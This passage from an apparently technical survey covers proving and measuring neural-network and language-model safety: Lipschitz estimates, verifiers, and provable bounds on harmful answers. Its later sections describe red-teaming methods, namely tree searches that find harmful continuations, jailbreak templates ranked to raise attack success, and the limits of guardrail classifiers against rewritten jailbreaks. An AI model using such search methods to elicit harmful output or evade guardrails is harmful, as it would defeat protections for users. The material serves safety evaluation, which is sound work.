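For example, suppose eleven evenly spaced tests from 0 to 1 all score −1. If *L* is 10, each test clears a distance of 0.1 on either side, so together they clear the whole interval. But if the score has the spike that the surrogate missed, which is 0.001 wide and reaches +1, the score must change by 2 within a distance of 0.0005, so *L* is at least 4,000. At *L* = 4,000, the eleven tests clear only 0.5% of the interval.

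In the cube with the hidden unsafe ball, the score is 0.1 minus the distance to the ball's centre, so *L* is 1. A tester who knows the ball's radius but not its position can be sure of hitting it with a fine enough grid. The tester cuts each axis into *k* equal parts and tests the centre of every small cube. In *d* dimensions, every point in a small cube is within √*d*/(2*k*) of its centre. If *k* is at least 5√*d*, that distance is at most 0.1, so at least one test must land in the ball.

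| Dimensions | Grid points per axis | Grid points that cannot miss the ball | Random draws for a 95% chance of hitting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 64 | 95 |
| 3 | 9 | 729 | 715 |
| 5 | 12 | 248,832 | 57,000 |
| 10 | 16 | 1.1 trillion | 12 billion |

In ten dimensions, a grid that is certain to hit a ball of known size takes about 1.1 trillion tests, roughly a hundred times as many as random search needs for a 95% chance. But 1.1 trillion random draws would miss the ball with a probability of only about 10^−122, so the grid is hardly better than random search for this task.

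The Lipschitz constant is more useful when the scores are far below zero. If the constant is 1 and the centre of a ten-dimensional unit cube scores −1.6, that one test proves the cube contains no unsafe input, because the corners are only 1.58 away and the score cannot rise to zero over that distance. Without the constant, no number of random draws could prove this.

When the scores are closer to zero, the number of tests depends heavily on *L*. If all the scores are around −0.1, proving that the ten-dimensional cube contains no unsafe input takes about 1.1 trillion tests when *L* is 1 and about 1,000 times as many when *L* is 2.

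### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

Multiplying the constants of a neural network's layers gives an upper limit on *L*. The limit is quick to calculate but often far too high, because the layers rarely all amplify the same change by their maximum amounts. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a limit of 1,024, even if the network's true constant is 5. In ten dimensions, using a limit that is ten times too high multiplies the number of tests needed by ten billion.

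Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to estimate the constant by sampling. Their method, CLEVER, takes an image that a classifier labels correctly and a wrong label. The margin is the classifier's rating for the right label minus its rating for the wrong one. CLEVER then works like this:

1. Draw 1,024 random points near the image and calculate the margin's steepest slope at each one.
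2. Keep the largest slope, and repeat until there are 500 of them.
3. Fit a *reverse Weibull* distribution to these 500 values. This is the type of extreme value distribution that has a finite upper limit.
4. Use that limit as *L* and divide the image's margin by it.

The result is a distance within which no change to the image should make the classifier assign the wrong label. Weng and colleagues prove that this is true if *L* is the real constant. But the fitted limit used for *L* can be too low, which makes the distance too large.

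Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER's distances with the sizes of changes that had already fooled the classifiers. A correct guarantee can never be larger than a successful attack, but for some images an attack had succeeded within the distance that CLEVER implied was safe. This happened for at most 4% of images on two large image classifiers and up to 25% on a third, Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues say that the gaps were fairly small.

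*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed that the error can be much larger. Suppose a developer modifies an easily fooled classifier so that it first rounds every input number to a multiple of 1/255. The classifier behaves almost as before, but its output is now flat nearly everywhere, with jumps between levels. Every sampled slope is zero, so CLEVER treats the output as constant and rates the classifier as extremely robust.

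CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, so Goodfellow also considered replacing each jump with a steep ramp. Suppose the input is a single number and the ramps fill a billionth of its range. On the ramps, the output changes a billion times as fast as before. But there is a 99.95% chance that all 512,000 of CLEVER's samples would miss the ramps, and CLEVER would then measure a slope of zero.

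This is the same gradient masking that made weak image defences look strong in adversarial tests. Goodfellow adds that rounding errors can cause it by accident, and that nothing in CLEVER's output shows when this has happened. He also points out that CLEVER only estimates a bound and does not prove one.

The problem remains unsolved. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the available methods. Sampling methods such as CLEVER work on large networks but don't prove a limit. Optimisation methods can prove much tighter limits than multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants does, but they take far more computation. One method finds the exact constant for networks built from simple on-off units, but only when the networks are small.

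Such proofs are even harder for transformers, the design behind most language models. Their standard attention step has no overall Lipschitz constant, because its output can change faster and faster as the input numbers grow. Researchers have designed versions of attention that have one, but the known bounds on it still rise with the length of the text.

Developers can also build a network so that an upper limit on its Lipschitz constant is known in advance. If training keeps every layer's constant at 1 or below, the whole network's constant is also at most 1. Luo and colleagues warn that such constraints can reduce what a network can learn.

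### Calculating the outputs of a whole region

Formal verification determines whether any input in a given set makes a network's output meet a condition defined as unsafe. A program called a *verifier* either finds such an input, which the tester can check by running the network, or proves that there is none.

The simplest technique is *interval propagation*. The verifier feeds the network a range for each input number, instead of a single value, and calculates the range that each layer could produce.

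Suppose a network compares two sensor readings, *x* and *y*, both between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units, *a* = max(0, *x* − *y*) and *b* = max(0, *y* − *x*). A unit that replaces negative numbers with zero is called a *ReLU*. The severity score is *a* + *b* − 1.6, so the network is unsafe if *a* + *b* reaches 1.6 for any input.

For the whole region, *x* − *y* is between −1 and 1, so *a* and *b* are each between 0 and 1. These ranges allow a score as high as 1 + 1 − 1.6, or 0.4, so the verifier can't rule out an unsafe input. The region contains no unsafe input, though. Whenever *a* is above zero, *b* is zero, so *a* + *b* never exceeds 1 and the score never exceeds −0.6. Interval propagation misses this because it bounds the two units separately.

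The verifier can recover by cutting the region in half and repeating the calculation:

| Region | Range of *a* | Range of *b* | Highest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All *x* from 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.4 | undecided |
| *x* from 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | −0.1 | safe |
| *x* from 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.1 | safe |

Both halves are safe, so the network has no unsafe input in the region. This method gives a proof, whereas the Part-X algorithm also splits regions but labels them with a statistical model. If a region remains undecided, the verifier keeps splitting it until every part has a label or is too small to split.

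### Why verification takes so long

If a verifier halves the range of each input number once, ten numbers give 1,024 regions, and each additional number doubles the count. The verifier can instead split the problem into cases by how the ReLU units behave. Within a given region, some units always output zero, others always pass their input through unchanged, and the rest are undecided. Once the verifier assumes one of these two behaviors for each undecided unit, the network becomes a linear formula whose highest output is easy to find. But 64 undecided units have about 18 billion billion combinations. Good verifiers can often rule out many combinations at once, but not always.

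The yes-or-no question is *NP-complete*, so a quick method for answering it would also solve thousands of other problems that seem to be hard. One of these is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with many true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables makes every clause true.

A small network can represent the puzzle. Each input is 1 for true or 0 for false. The unit max(0, *C* − *A* − *B*) outputs 1 if the clause above is false and 0 if it is true. The network has one such unit per clause, and its severity score is minus the sum of their outputs. An input scores zero, which counts as unsafe, exactly when it makes every clause true. So a verifier that could always quickly tell whether a network like this has an unsafe input could also quickly solve any 3-SAT puzzle.

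Verification is hard in the worst case, but verifiers settle many real questions in seconds, including some about the network for predicting car collisions that Webb and colleagues used. Still, nobody can promise in advance that a given network will be easy to verify. Calculating a network's exact Lipschitz constant is at least as hard as verification in the worst case.

### Measuring how much of a region is unsafe

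When a verifier finds an unsafe input, the tester may want to know whether it is a rare exception or one of many. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) studies how to measure the share of a region that is unsafe.

One exact method uses a verifier to check whether a region contains an unsafe input and whether it contains a safe one. If it contains both, the method splits the region in half and repeats the checks on each half. Otherwise, the whole region is either safe or unsafe. In a small example with two input variables, each rounded to two decimal places, 8,951 of the 10,201 possible inputs were unsafe, or 87.7%.

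Counting unsafe inputs is thought to be harder than deciding whether any exist. In the 3-SAT network, each solution corresponds to one unsafe input, so counting the unsafe inputs also counts the solutions. Marzari and colleagues use this kind of link to prove that the counting problem is *#P-complete*, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

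A faster method, CountingProVe, gives an approximate answer. It cuts the region in two, keeps one half at random, and repeats until the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count. It then doubles that count once for each cut, to make up for the discarded halves. The estimate is right on average, so it is more than twice the true value at most half the time. If a tester runs the method ten times and halves the lowest estimate, the result has less than a one in 1,000 chance of being above the true value.

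This method gives a reliable lower limit on how much of the region is unsafe, but a safety claim needs an upper limit. Its estimates are also poor when less than about 1% of the region is unsafe, which is often the case that matters most.

A second method, ε-ProVe, gives an upper limit on the unsafe share of each part of a region. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, draw 3,500 random inputs from a region. They label the region safe if all the inputs are safe, label it unsafe if all are unsafe, and split it if the results are mixed. The method relies on *tolerance limits*, a statistical result from 1942 that works much like the rule of three. If more than 0.5% of a region were unsafe, the chance that 3,500 draws would all be safe is less than 0.995^3,500, or about 2 in 100 million.

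Testing one region at 99.9% confidence would need only about 1,400 draws. The method uses 3,500 because it examines many regions, and each one is another chance to make a mistake. It could examine 40,000 regions and still have less than a 0.1% chance of labeling any region "safe" when more than 0.5% of it is unsafe.

On a network with two inputs and two layers of 32 units, ε-ProVe labelled 43.69% of the region safe in 0.3 seconds. The exact method took 196 minutes and found 44.46% to be safe. For two larger networks, ε-ProVe labelled the whole region safe, and a formal verifier confirmed this.

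But a "safe" label from ε-ProVe, like the labels from conformal inference, allows a small part of a region, here up to 0.5%, to be unsafe, so it doesn't prove that the region contains no unsafe input.

### Agents that passed every test

In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues compared ordinary testing with verification on the same models. They trained 25 agents to cross a grid without hitting randomly placed obstacles. Each agent was a small network with eight inputs: its position, the target's position, and readings from four sensors that detect obstacles in neighbouring cells. The safety rule was that an agent must never move towards an obstacle that its sensors detect.

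The researchers tested each of the 25 agents for 500 episodes, or about 120,000 actions, and none hit an obstacle. But verification found unsafe inputs, and when they started the agents near those inputs, between 1.1% and 2.1% of runs ended in a collision.

The paper's results table gives the unsafe share as 0.05 to 0.09, with no unit. The text defines it as a percentage of the input region, so the values are 0.05% to 0.09%, not 5% to 9%. Even at these lower rates, we would expect 120,000 uniform random draws from the region to include 60 to 108 unsafe inputs. The agents encountered none, so their test inputs can't have been spread evenly over the region that Corsi and colleagues verified. The unsafe share of the region is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent fails in normal use.

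Corsi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, that had to reach a target without a map. Its network had 17 inputs, including 15 distance readings from a laser scanner. The network set a forward speed and a turning speed, each of which could take any value in a range, instead of choosing between four moves. They trained the robots with two methods, PPO and TD3.

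| Agents | Collisions in ordinary runs | Unsafe share of the verified region | Collisions in runs starting near unsafe inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0% | 0.05% to 0.09% | 1.1% to 2.1% |
| Robot, trained with PPO | 1% to 2% | 0.8% to 2.8% | 17% to 23% |
| Robot, trained with TD3 | 1% to 2% | 1.0% to 6.5% | 12% to 34% |

Ordinary testing had already shown that the robots sometimes crashed. Verification also showed where they were likely to crash, and starting them there made collisions roughly ten to thirty times as common.

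Unsafe inputs differed between robots, even those trained in the same way. When Corsi and colleagues started four of the robots near the unsafe inputs of a fifth, the four crashed in only 1% to 3% of runs, about as often as in ordinary testing. In the grid experiment, the unsafe areas also moved as an agent kept training. A developer who retrains a model therefore has to verify it again, and a list of one model's unsafe inputs may not help with testing another.

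### Combining proof with sampling

Even when a verifier can't decide every region, its partial result can improve an estimate of the failure rate. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) proposes using a method related to interval propagation to prove as much of the input space safe as possible, then sampling only from the rest. The paper presents no experiments, but the arithmetic is promising.

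Suppose a verifier proves that inputs making up 99.9% of the input distribution are safe. The tester then draws 3,000 random inputs from the remaining 0.1% and sees no failures. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate there, so the bound on the overall failure rate is 0.1% of 0.1%, or one in a million. Plain sampling would need three million draws for the same bound. Unlike the estimates from importance sampling or splitting, this is a true upper confidence bound, because the verifier has proved that the untested part is safe.

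### What a proof covers

A proof applies only to the rule the tester wrote down. In the grid experiment, each move always takes the agent to the intended cell, so the rule covers every possible collision, and an agent with no unsafe inputs could never crash. The robot's sensors and movements are less predictable, so Corsi and colleagues checked a limited list of rules. A robot that satisfied all of them could still crash in a way the list didn't include.

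The rules also describe the network's inputs, not the robot's surroundings. The robot's laser readings are about 13 degrees apart, so neighbouring beams are about 23 centimetres apart at a distance of one metre. A chair leg could fit between them, and a proof about how the robot responds to its readings would not cover that case.

Most such rules concern a single decision, so a robot that never drives towards an obstacle it detects could still steer itself into a corner over many steps. Corsi and colleagues say that writing rules about whole sequences of steps, and checking them efficiently, is an open problem.

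The proof also covers only the stated inputs. If a verifier proves that a model is safe for all sensor readings between 0 and 1, the proof doesn't cover a reading of 1.7 from a broken sensor. A larger region would include more of these cases, but interval propagation becomes less precise as the region grows, so the verifier has to split the region more times. Even the networks in these experiments, which are tiny by current standards, took a lot of computation to analyse exactly.

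## Proved bounds for language models

Formal verifiers can prove or disprove claims about networks with a few dozen units. Language models have billions of parameters, and the errors of methods such as interval propagation grow with each layer until the calculated output range is too wide to be useful. Researchers have therefore proved narrower claims. Some cover every answer to a single prompt, and others cover a stated collection of prompts, all small edits to a prompt, or a region of a safety classifier's internal activations.

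### Every answer to one prompt

For a fixed prompt, a language model's possible answers form a tree. The answer can begin with any token in the vocabulary, any token can follow that one, and so on. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path, so a tester who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate it exactly, without sampling. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use this to put limits on the elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to the prompt breaks a stated rule. Their method works like this:

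1. Start with an empty answer, which has a probability of 1.
2. Take the most probable unfinished answer and run the model on it once, to get the probability of every possible next token.
3. Have the judge check any answers that are now finished.
4. Add up the probabilities of the finished answers that break the rule. This is the lower limit.
5. Add the probabilities of all unfinished answers, since any of them could still break the rule. This is the upper limit.
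6. Repeat from step 2 until the limits are close enough or the budget runs out.

Suppose a model has only three tokens, "no", "but" and "yes", and every answer is two tokens long. The rule forbids answers that end in "yes".

| First token | Its probability | Then "no" | Then "but" | Then "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 90% | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| but | 8% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| yes | 2% | 10% | 10% | 80% |

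The method needs four runs of the model to get the exact answer:

| Run | Answer so far | Forbidden answers found | Still unfinished | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 0% | 100% | 0% to 100% |
| 2 | no | 0.9% | 10% | 0.9% to 10.9% |
| 3 | but | 3.3% | 2% | 3.3% to 5.3% |
| 4 | yes | 4.9% | 0% | 4.9% |

A tester who sampled 100 answers would use 200 runs. If five of the answers broke the rule, the two-sided 95% interval would be 1.6% to 11.3%. After three runs, the limits from the tree are already narrower than that interval, and they are certain.

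A real model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^160 possible 32-token answers, too many to explore in full. The method is useful only because models often put most of their probability on relatively few answers. At each step, it keeps at most 500 next tokens and counts the rest as unfinished, so the limits stay valid. Exploring the most probable beginning first is also the fastest order. A beginning is always at least as probable as any answer that continues it, so any method that accounts for all answers above a given probability must explore every beginning above that probability, and this one explores no others.

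### How tight the limits are

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. In one task, the model continued a provocative text under a system prompt designed to encourage bad behaviour, and a classifier judged whether the continuation was toxic. The researchers labelled a prompt "risky" if they could prove that its elicitation probability was above 10%, and "safe" if they could prove that it was not. The table shows their results for 300 prompts, with answers of up to 32 tokens.

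| Model | Average limits on the chance of toxic text | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9% to 32% | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B | 21% to 43% | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% to 100% | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68% to 97% | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% to 98% | 279 | 1 | 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. With 32 prompts running at once, a single GPU could finish all 300 in under 25 minutes, though the largest model needed two GPUs.

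Wadhwa and colleagues compared their tree method with one that samples answers and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. On the toxicity task, the tree method proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky, with 4.4 times fewer runs of the model. But this is a weak baseline, because drawing the same answer twice adds nothing to its total. A tester who accepts 95% confidence can instead count failures among the sampled answers. If four out of ten are toxic, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound is 15%. Ten answers of 32 tokens take 320 runs, while the tree method used about 595 per prompt on Gemma-3-12B. So for common failures, sampling gives nearly the same conclusion, and the main benefit of the tree method is that its bound is certain.

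The upper limit matters most for rare failures, and it is still high. In the toxicity tests, unfinished answers accounted for about 22% to 39% of the probability on average. Proving that fewer than one answer in a million breaks the rule would require shrinking that share below one in a million, and the number of unfinished answers to explore grows quickly as answers get longer or more varied. The "safe" label is also weak. If a prompt has a 10% chance of drawing a toxic answer, a user who tries it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one.

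The limits also apply only to the stated length. An answer that reaches 32 tokens counts as finished, so the method misses any harm that would have come later. The judge must give the same verdict every time it sees the same answer. The tester also needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't use the method on a model they can reach only through a company's interface, though its developer could.

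Reasoning models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, and these chains are too long for a full tree to cover. Wadhwa and colleagues instead sampled 50 chains for each prompt and calculated bounds for the answer that follows each one. Even when the chain had drafted secure code, the final answer had a proven chance above 10% of being insecure in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. A developer who read only the chains would have missed this risk. The proof covers only answers that follow the sampled chains.

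### Lower limits from a guided search

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* searches the same kind of tree for harmful answers, which can give a positive lower bound even when no sampled answer is harmful and the Clopper-Pearson lower bound is therefore zero. Before the search, the researchers collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model. They then find the average difference between the tested model's activations on the two sets, much as Angell and colleagues did to make a less safe copy of a model. The search favours beginnings of answers that are fairly probable and whose activations point in the harmful direction. Once the judge marks a beginning as harmful, every continuation also counts as harmful, so the method adds the probability of the whole branch to the lower bound and searches elsewhere.

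The activations affect only where the method searches. If they misdirect the search, it finds fewer harmful answers and the lower bound is smaller, but the bound is still correct because the method adds up only the exact probabilities of the harmful branches it has found.

In one test, the researchers asked Llama-3.2-3B for the ingredients of an explosive, and the judge counted an answer as harmful if it contained one of three chemical names. A budget of 1,000 generated tokens gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million on the chance of a harmful answer. Plain sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers and gave an upper confidence bound of 5.2%, more than 100,000 times the lower bound.

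The lower limit depended strongly on the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. For a similar question to Phi-4, it was about 2 × 10^−14 at a temperature of 1 and 4 × 10^−34 at 0.4. At 0.2 the search found nothing. A limit as small as 10^−34 has no practical meaning on its own, because the true probability could be close to it or many orders of magnitude higher. The examples the search finds may be more useful. In one case, a rare first token, "IAA", was consistently among the model's ten most probable choices, and answers that began with it listed the ingredients. A developer could train the model against such answers.

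A lower limit can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues built a faster version of this search and compared it with their own method, using the same budget per prompt. The search proved fewer prompts risky than their method did, and it proved none safe.

### What a refusal can hide

In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) use a much smaller tree to compare models that look equally safe. They gave four open-weight models 100 harmful requests. None gave a harmful answer when the models always took the most probable next token. They then followed the two most probable tokens at each step for eight tokens, which gives at most 256 beginnings per request. A second model judged each beginning, and the researchers added up the probabilities of those it judged harmful.

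| Model | Harmful probability, plain requests | Harmful probability, worst of 18 jailbreak templates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.4% | 90.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.1% | 78.2% |

Mistral-7B refused every request when it always took the most probable token, but it would often begin a harmful answer if it sampled tokens instead.

These figures count only the beginnings that the tree kept. If the two most probable tokens hold 80% of the probability at each step, the tree keeps only 0.8^8, or 17%, after eight steps. Kapoor and colleagues count the rest as unknown. A low figure can therefore mean either that a model rarely gives harmful answers or that it spreads its probability over many tokens. Such spreading could partly explain Mistral-7B's lower figure under the templates. Reporting the unknown share next to each figure would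 also give an upper limit. Eight tokens are only about six words, so the judge can detect whether an answer has started to comply but not whether it goes on to say anything dangerous.

The figures were still useful for ranking prompts. Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 full answers for each of 540 combinations of request and template, and had a different judge score them. Prompts with a higher harmful probability in the tree tended to produce more harmful answers, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73. Picking the template with the highest figure for each request made the attack succeed 2.6 to 7.4 times as often as picking one at random.

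### A collection of prompts

If a tester draws prompts at random from a stated distribution, guarantees about individual prompts can support a statistical claim about the whole distribution. Wadhwa and colleagues paired each basic request with 100 to 200 adversarial system prompts, drew 300 of these pairs, and counted how many their method proved risky. They then used the Clopper-Pearson interval to get a lower bound on the share of risky prompts in the whole collection.

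For Qwen3-4B on the toxicity task, 54 of the 300 prompts were risky, so with 95% confidence at least 14% of the collection is risky. This count treats the 104 undecided prompts as not risky. If all of them were risky, the total would be 158, and the upper end of the interval would be about 58%. Most of the uncertainty comes from these undecided prompts.

Another task tested whether models leak private data. The prompt listed five names with their email addresses, taken from a public archive of emails from the energy company Enron, and then gave a sixth name. An answer broke the rule if it contained any of 3,294 real addresses from the archive. For each model, with 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts were risky, meaning they had a proven chance above 10% of drawing a real address. The five models' intervals overlapped, so the test could not show which one leaked least. On the insecure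 code task, the lower bound was at least 27% for every model. The paper's introduction gives 42% for all three tasks, but its detailed results support that figure only for the privacy task.

This measure complements the failure rate, which can't distinguish a model that always fails on a few prompts from one that has a small chance of failing on each prompt. Only the first has any risky prompts. The result applies only to the stated collection, which is small here. The privacy task had 50 basic requests, so the collection contains at most 10,000 prompts. At 300 prompts every 25 minutes, a tester could check all of them in about 14 hours and would not need the confidence interval. Neither approach covers system prompts outside the collection.

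### All small edits to a prompt

*Randomised smoothing*, a technique from image classification, can prove that no small change to an input defeats a classifier, whatever network the classifier uses. The tester makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each one, and records the share *p* that the classifier flags as harmful. The resulting averaged classifier flags the input if *p* is above a threshold *τ*, such as one half.

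Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ* in every direction. If an attacker moves the input by a distance *d*, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by *d*. The attacker gains most if the copies that the classifier misses all lie on the side towards which the cloud moves, behind a flat boundary. This is the same worst-case shape as in the relation between failure rate and distance for adversarial examples. With a flat boundary, the share of flagged copies falls to

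Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below *z*. No other arrangement makes it fall further. Setting this equal to the threshold gives the largest change that the averaged classifier is sure to withstand:

*R* = *σ*(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*τ*)).

If the classifier flags 99% of the copies, *σ* is 0.25, and the threshold is one half, then *R* is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. The tester doesn't need to know the network's Lipschitz constant, because the averaging limits how fast the result can change.

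The tester estimates *p* by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence. If the classifier flags all of 1,000 copies, the 95% lower bound on *p* is 99.7% and *R* is 0.69. If it flags all of a million copies, *R* rises only to 1.13.

The proof covers the averaged classifier but not the original. Suppose the input is a single number, and the original classifier flags everything except inputs in an interval 0.001 wide. With a *σ* of 0.1, only about 0.4% of the noisy copies of an input in the middle of that interval land inside it. The original classifier flags the other 99.6%, so the averaged classifier flags the input with an *R* of about 0.27, even though the original lets that input through. A developer who wants the guarantee therefore has to deploy the averaged version, which runs the original classifier on many noisy copies of every query.

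### Smoothing applied to text

Prompts are strings of tokens, so a tester can't add Gaussian noise to them directly. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead change each token with a small probability *β*, either by masking it or by replacing it with a random token. A second model repairs the damaged text, and a safety detector, which is a language model instructed to identify harmful requests, labels the result safe or unsafe.

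The masking version has a simple proof. Suppose the attacker changes *d* tokens. With probability *β*^*d*, the random masking covers all of them, and the noisy copies of the original and edited prompts are identical. Otherwise, at worst, the detector misses the edited prompt. The share of flagged copies therefore falls by at most 1 − *β*^*d*.

This guarantee weakens quickly. If *β* is 0.1 and the detector flags every noisy copy of the original, the share for the edited prompt is guaranteed to be at least 10% after one change, 1% after two and 0.1% after three. Chen and colleagues therefore had to set an extremely low threshold, under which a prompt counts as harmful if the detector flags more than about 46 noisy copies in a million. With this threshold, the guarantee covers at most four changes if the detector flags every copy, and one if it flags 99% of them. When they raised the threshold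 to 10%, the guarantee covered no changes for any prompt.

Such a low threshold could easily flag harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues chose it by running the detector on 100,000 noisy copies of each of a set of harmless prompts. If the detector flags none of a prompt's copies, the 99% upper bound on its false-alarm rate for that prompt is 46 in a million. They used the same prompts to set the threshold and to check it, so they don't claim a false-alarm rate for harmless prompts in general.

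The certification experiments used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, with a million noisy copies of each. The full set of tests took about two weeks on eight GPUs. With random replacement, the average guarantee was 2.02 token changes for a detector built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 1.54 for one built on Llama-3-8B. A manual estimate of how many tokens someone could change before a request stopped being harmful gave an average limit of 2.12, so for short requests the guarantee is nearly as large as it sensibly could be. For longer requests, made by repeating the short ones, the guarantee fell far below the limit.

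To imitate attackers who attach a string to a request, a second test kept the first ten tokens of each request unchanged and added padding at the end. The average guarantee for the Llama-3-8B detector rose to 6.41 changed tokens within the rest of the request and the padding. This does not prove that the detector withstands every attached string of six tokens. In both tests, the proof covers only replaced tokens, not inserted or deleted ones.

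Even a guarantee that holds for only two token changes covers far more prompts than anyone could test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about two trillion prompts differ from a given 20-token prompt in exactly two places. But nearly all of them are the same request with two tokens replaced at random, while real jailbreaks often rewrite the request completely or surround it with a long story. The proof also covers only the detector, so if the detector misses a request, the proof doesn't limit what the answering model might do.

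### Regions inside a safety classifier

Developers often protect a chatbot with a *guardrail classifier*, a smaller model that blocks harmful messages. The classifier turns each message into a list of activations. Its last step multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds the results, converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, and blocks the message if the score is above a threshold. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) prove statements about this last step only.

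They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, collected the activations for 10,000 toxic messages, and drew a box around these points. The lowest score in the box occurs where each activation with a positive weight is at the low end of its range and each one with a negative weight is at the high end. Interval propagation is exact here because there is only one layer.

For all three classifiers, every box contained points that the classifier would let through, even when the researchers replaced one large box with several smaller ones. A box around scattered points includes a lot of empty space, so such a point need not correspond to any real message. But some of the 10,000 toxic messages scored as low as 0.002 to 0.07, far below the thresholds, so the boxes were certain to contain failures. Running the classifiers on those messages would have shown this without a proof.

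The researchers also fitted bell curves to the activations and calculated the share of the fitted distribution above the threshold. They call this share "certified". The table compares this share with the share of 100 toxic test messages that each classifier caught at the same threshold.

| Classifier | Certified share | Toxic test messages caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100% |
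| BERT | 55% | 86% |

GPT-2 would rank first by certified share, although it caught the fewest toxic messages. The certified share describes the fitted bell curves, which may not match the distribution of real messages. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers had too few messages to fit the relationships between activations, so they treated the activations as independent within each bell curve.

The certified share also depends on the threshold. When the researchers lowered it until each classifier caught all 100 toxic test messages, the certified share rose to 100% for BERT and 98% for GPT-2. It stayed at 80% for Llama-3.1-8B, whose original threshold already caught all 100. But the lower thresholds also made BERT block 59 of the 100 harmless test messages and GPT-2 block 83.

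A tester can use a proof about a region of activations to draw conclusions about messages only if they know which messages land there. Kezins and colleagues point out that nobody can turn a point in the box back into text, so a failure in the region doesn't give the tester a message to fix. A more serious problem for safety is that the region can miss harmful messages. The single box for Llama-3.1-8B contained only 23% of new toxic messages, so even a perfect result would have left out most of them. The earlier layers of the network determine where each message lands, and the proof doesn't cover them. A jailbreak that changes how the network represents a request could land outside the region.

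### What each guarantee covers

None of these methods covers every prompt a user could send to a frontier model. Testers can't build a tree for every prompt, and smoothing extends a result for one prompt only to prompts that differ from it by a few replaced tokens.

| Guarantee | What it covers | What it assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits from the tree of answers (Wadhwa and colleagues) | All answers to one prompt, up to a set length | The judge is right, and the tester can read the token probabilities | Longer answers, other prompts, and failures among the unfinished answers |
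| Lower limit from a guided search | One prompt, from below only | The same | How high the probability could be |
| Harmful probability behind a refusal (Kapoor and colleagues) | The likeliest eight-token beginnings of answers to one prompt | The judge can recognise harm from a few words | All the beginnings that the tree dropped |
| Tree limits with a binomial interval | The share of risky prompts in a stated collection | The tester draws prompts at random from that collection | Prompts outside the collection |
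| Randomised smoothing (Chen and colleagues) | All replacements of a few tokens in one prompt | The developer deploys the averaged detector with a very low threshold | Insertions, deletions, rewording, and the model that answers |
| Regions of activations (Kezins and colleagues) | The last step of a guardrail classifier | Harmful messages land in the region | The rest of the network, and messages that land elsewhere |
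| Every prompt to a frontier model | No current method | | The whole question |

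## Weighing the evidence and reporting it

Testers who use several of these methods usually end up with different kinds of evidence, such as a random run with no failures, an adversarial search that found nothing, and a proof for part of the input space. The developer has to combine this evidence to decide whether to release the model. Kaur puts every result on the same scale by calculating how much it should change the odds that the model is too risky.

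### Likelihood ratios

Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under *elevated risk*, the model fails at a rate the developer can't accept. Under *acceptable risk*, it fails at a lower rate, for example half as high. The tester starts with prior odds of elevated risk, such as 1 to 4 (a 20% probability). The tester then multiplies these odds by each result's *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of that result if the risk is elevated divided by its probability if the risk is acceptable. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence of acceptable risk.

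Let *q*₁ be the chance that one trial finds harm if the risk is elevated, and *q*₀ the chance if it is acceptable. (Under random search, the same symbols stood for a judge's accuracy.) If the trials are independent, all *n* pass with probability (1−*q*₁)^*n* under elevated risk and (1−*q*₀)^*n* under acceptable risk. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is therefore

[(1−*q*₁)/(1−*q*₀)]^*n*.

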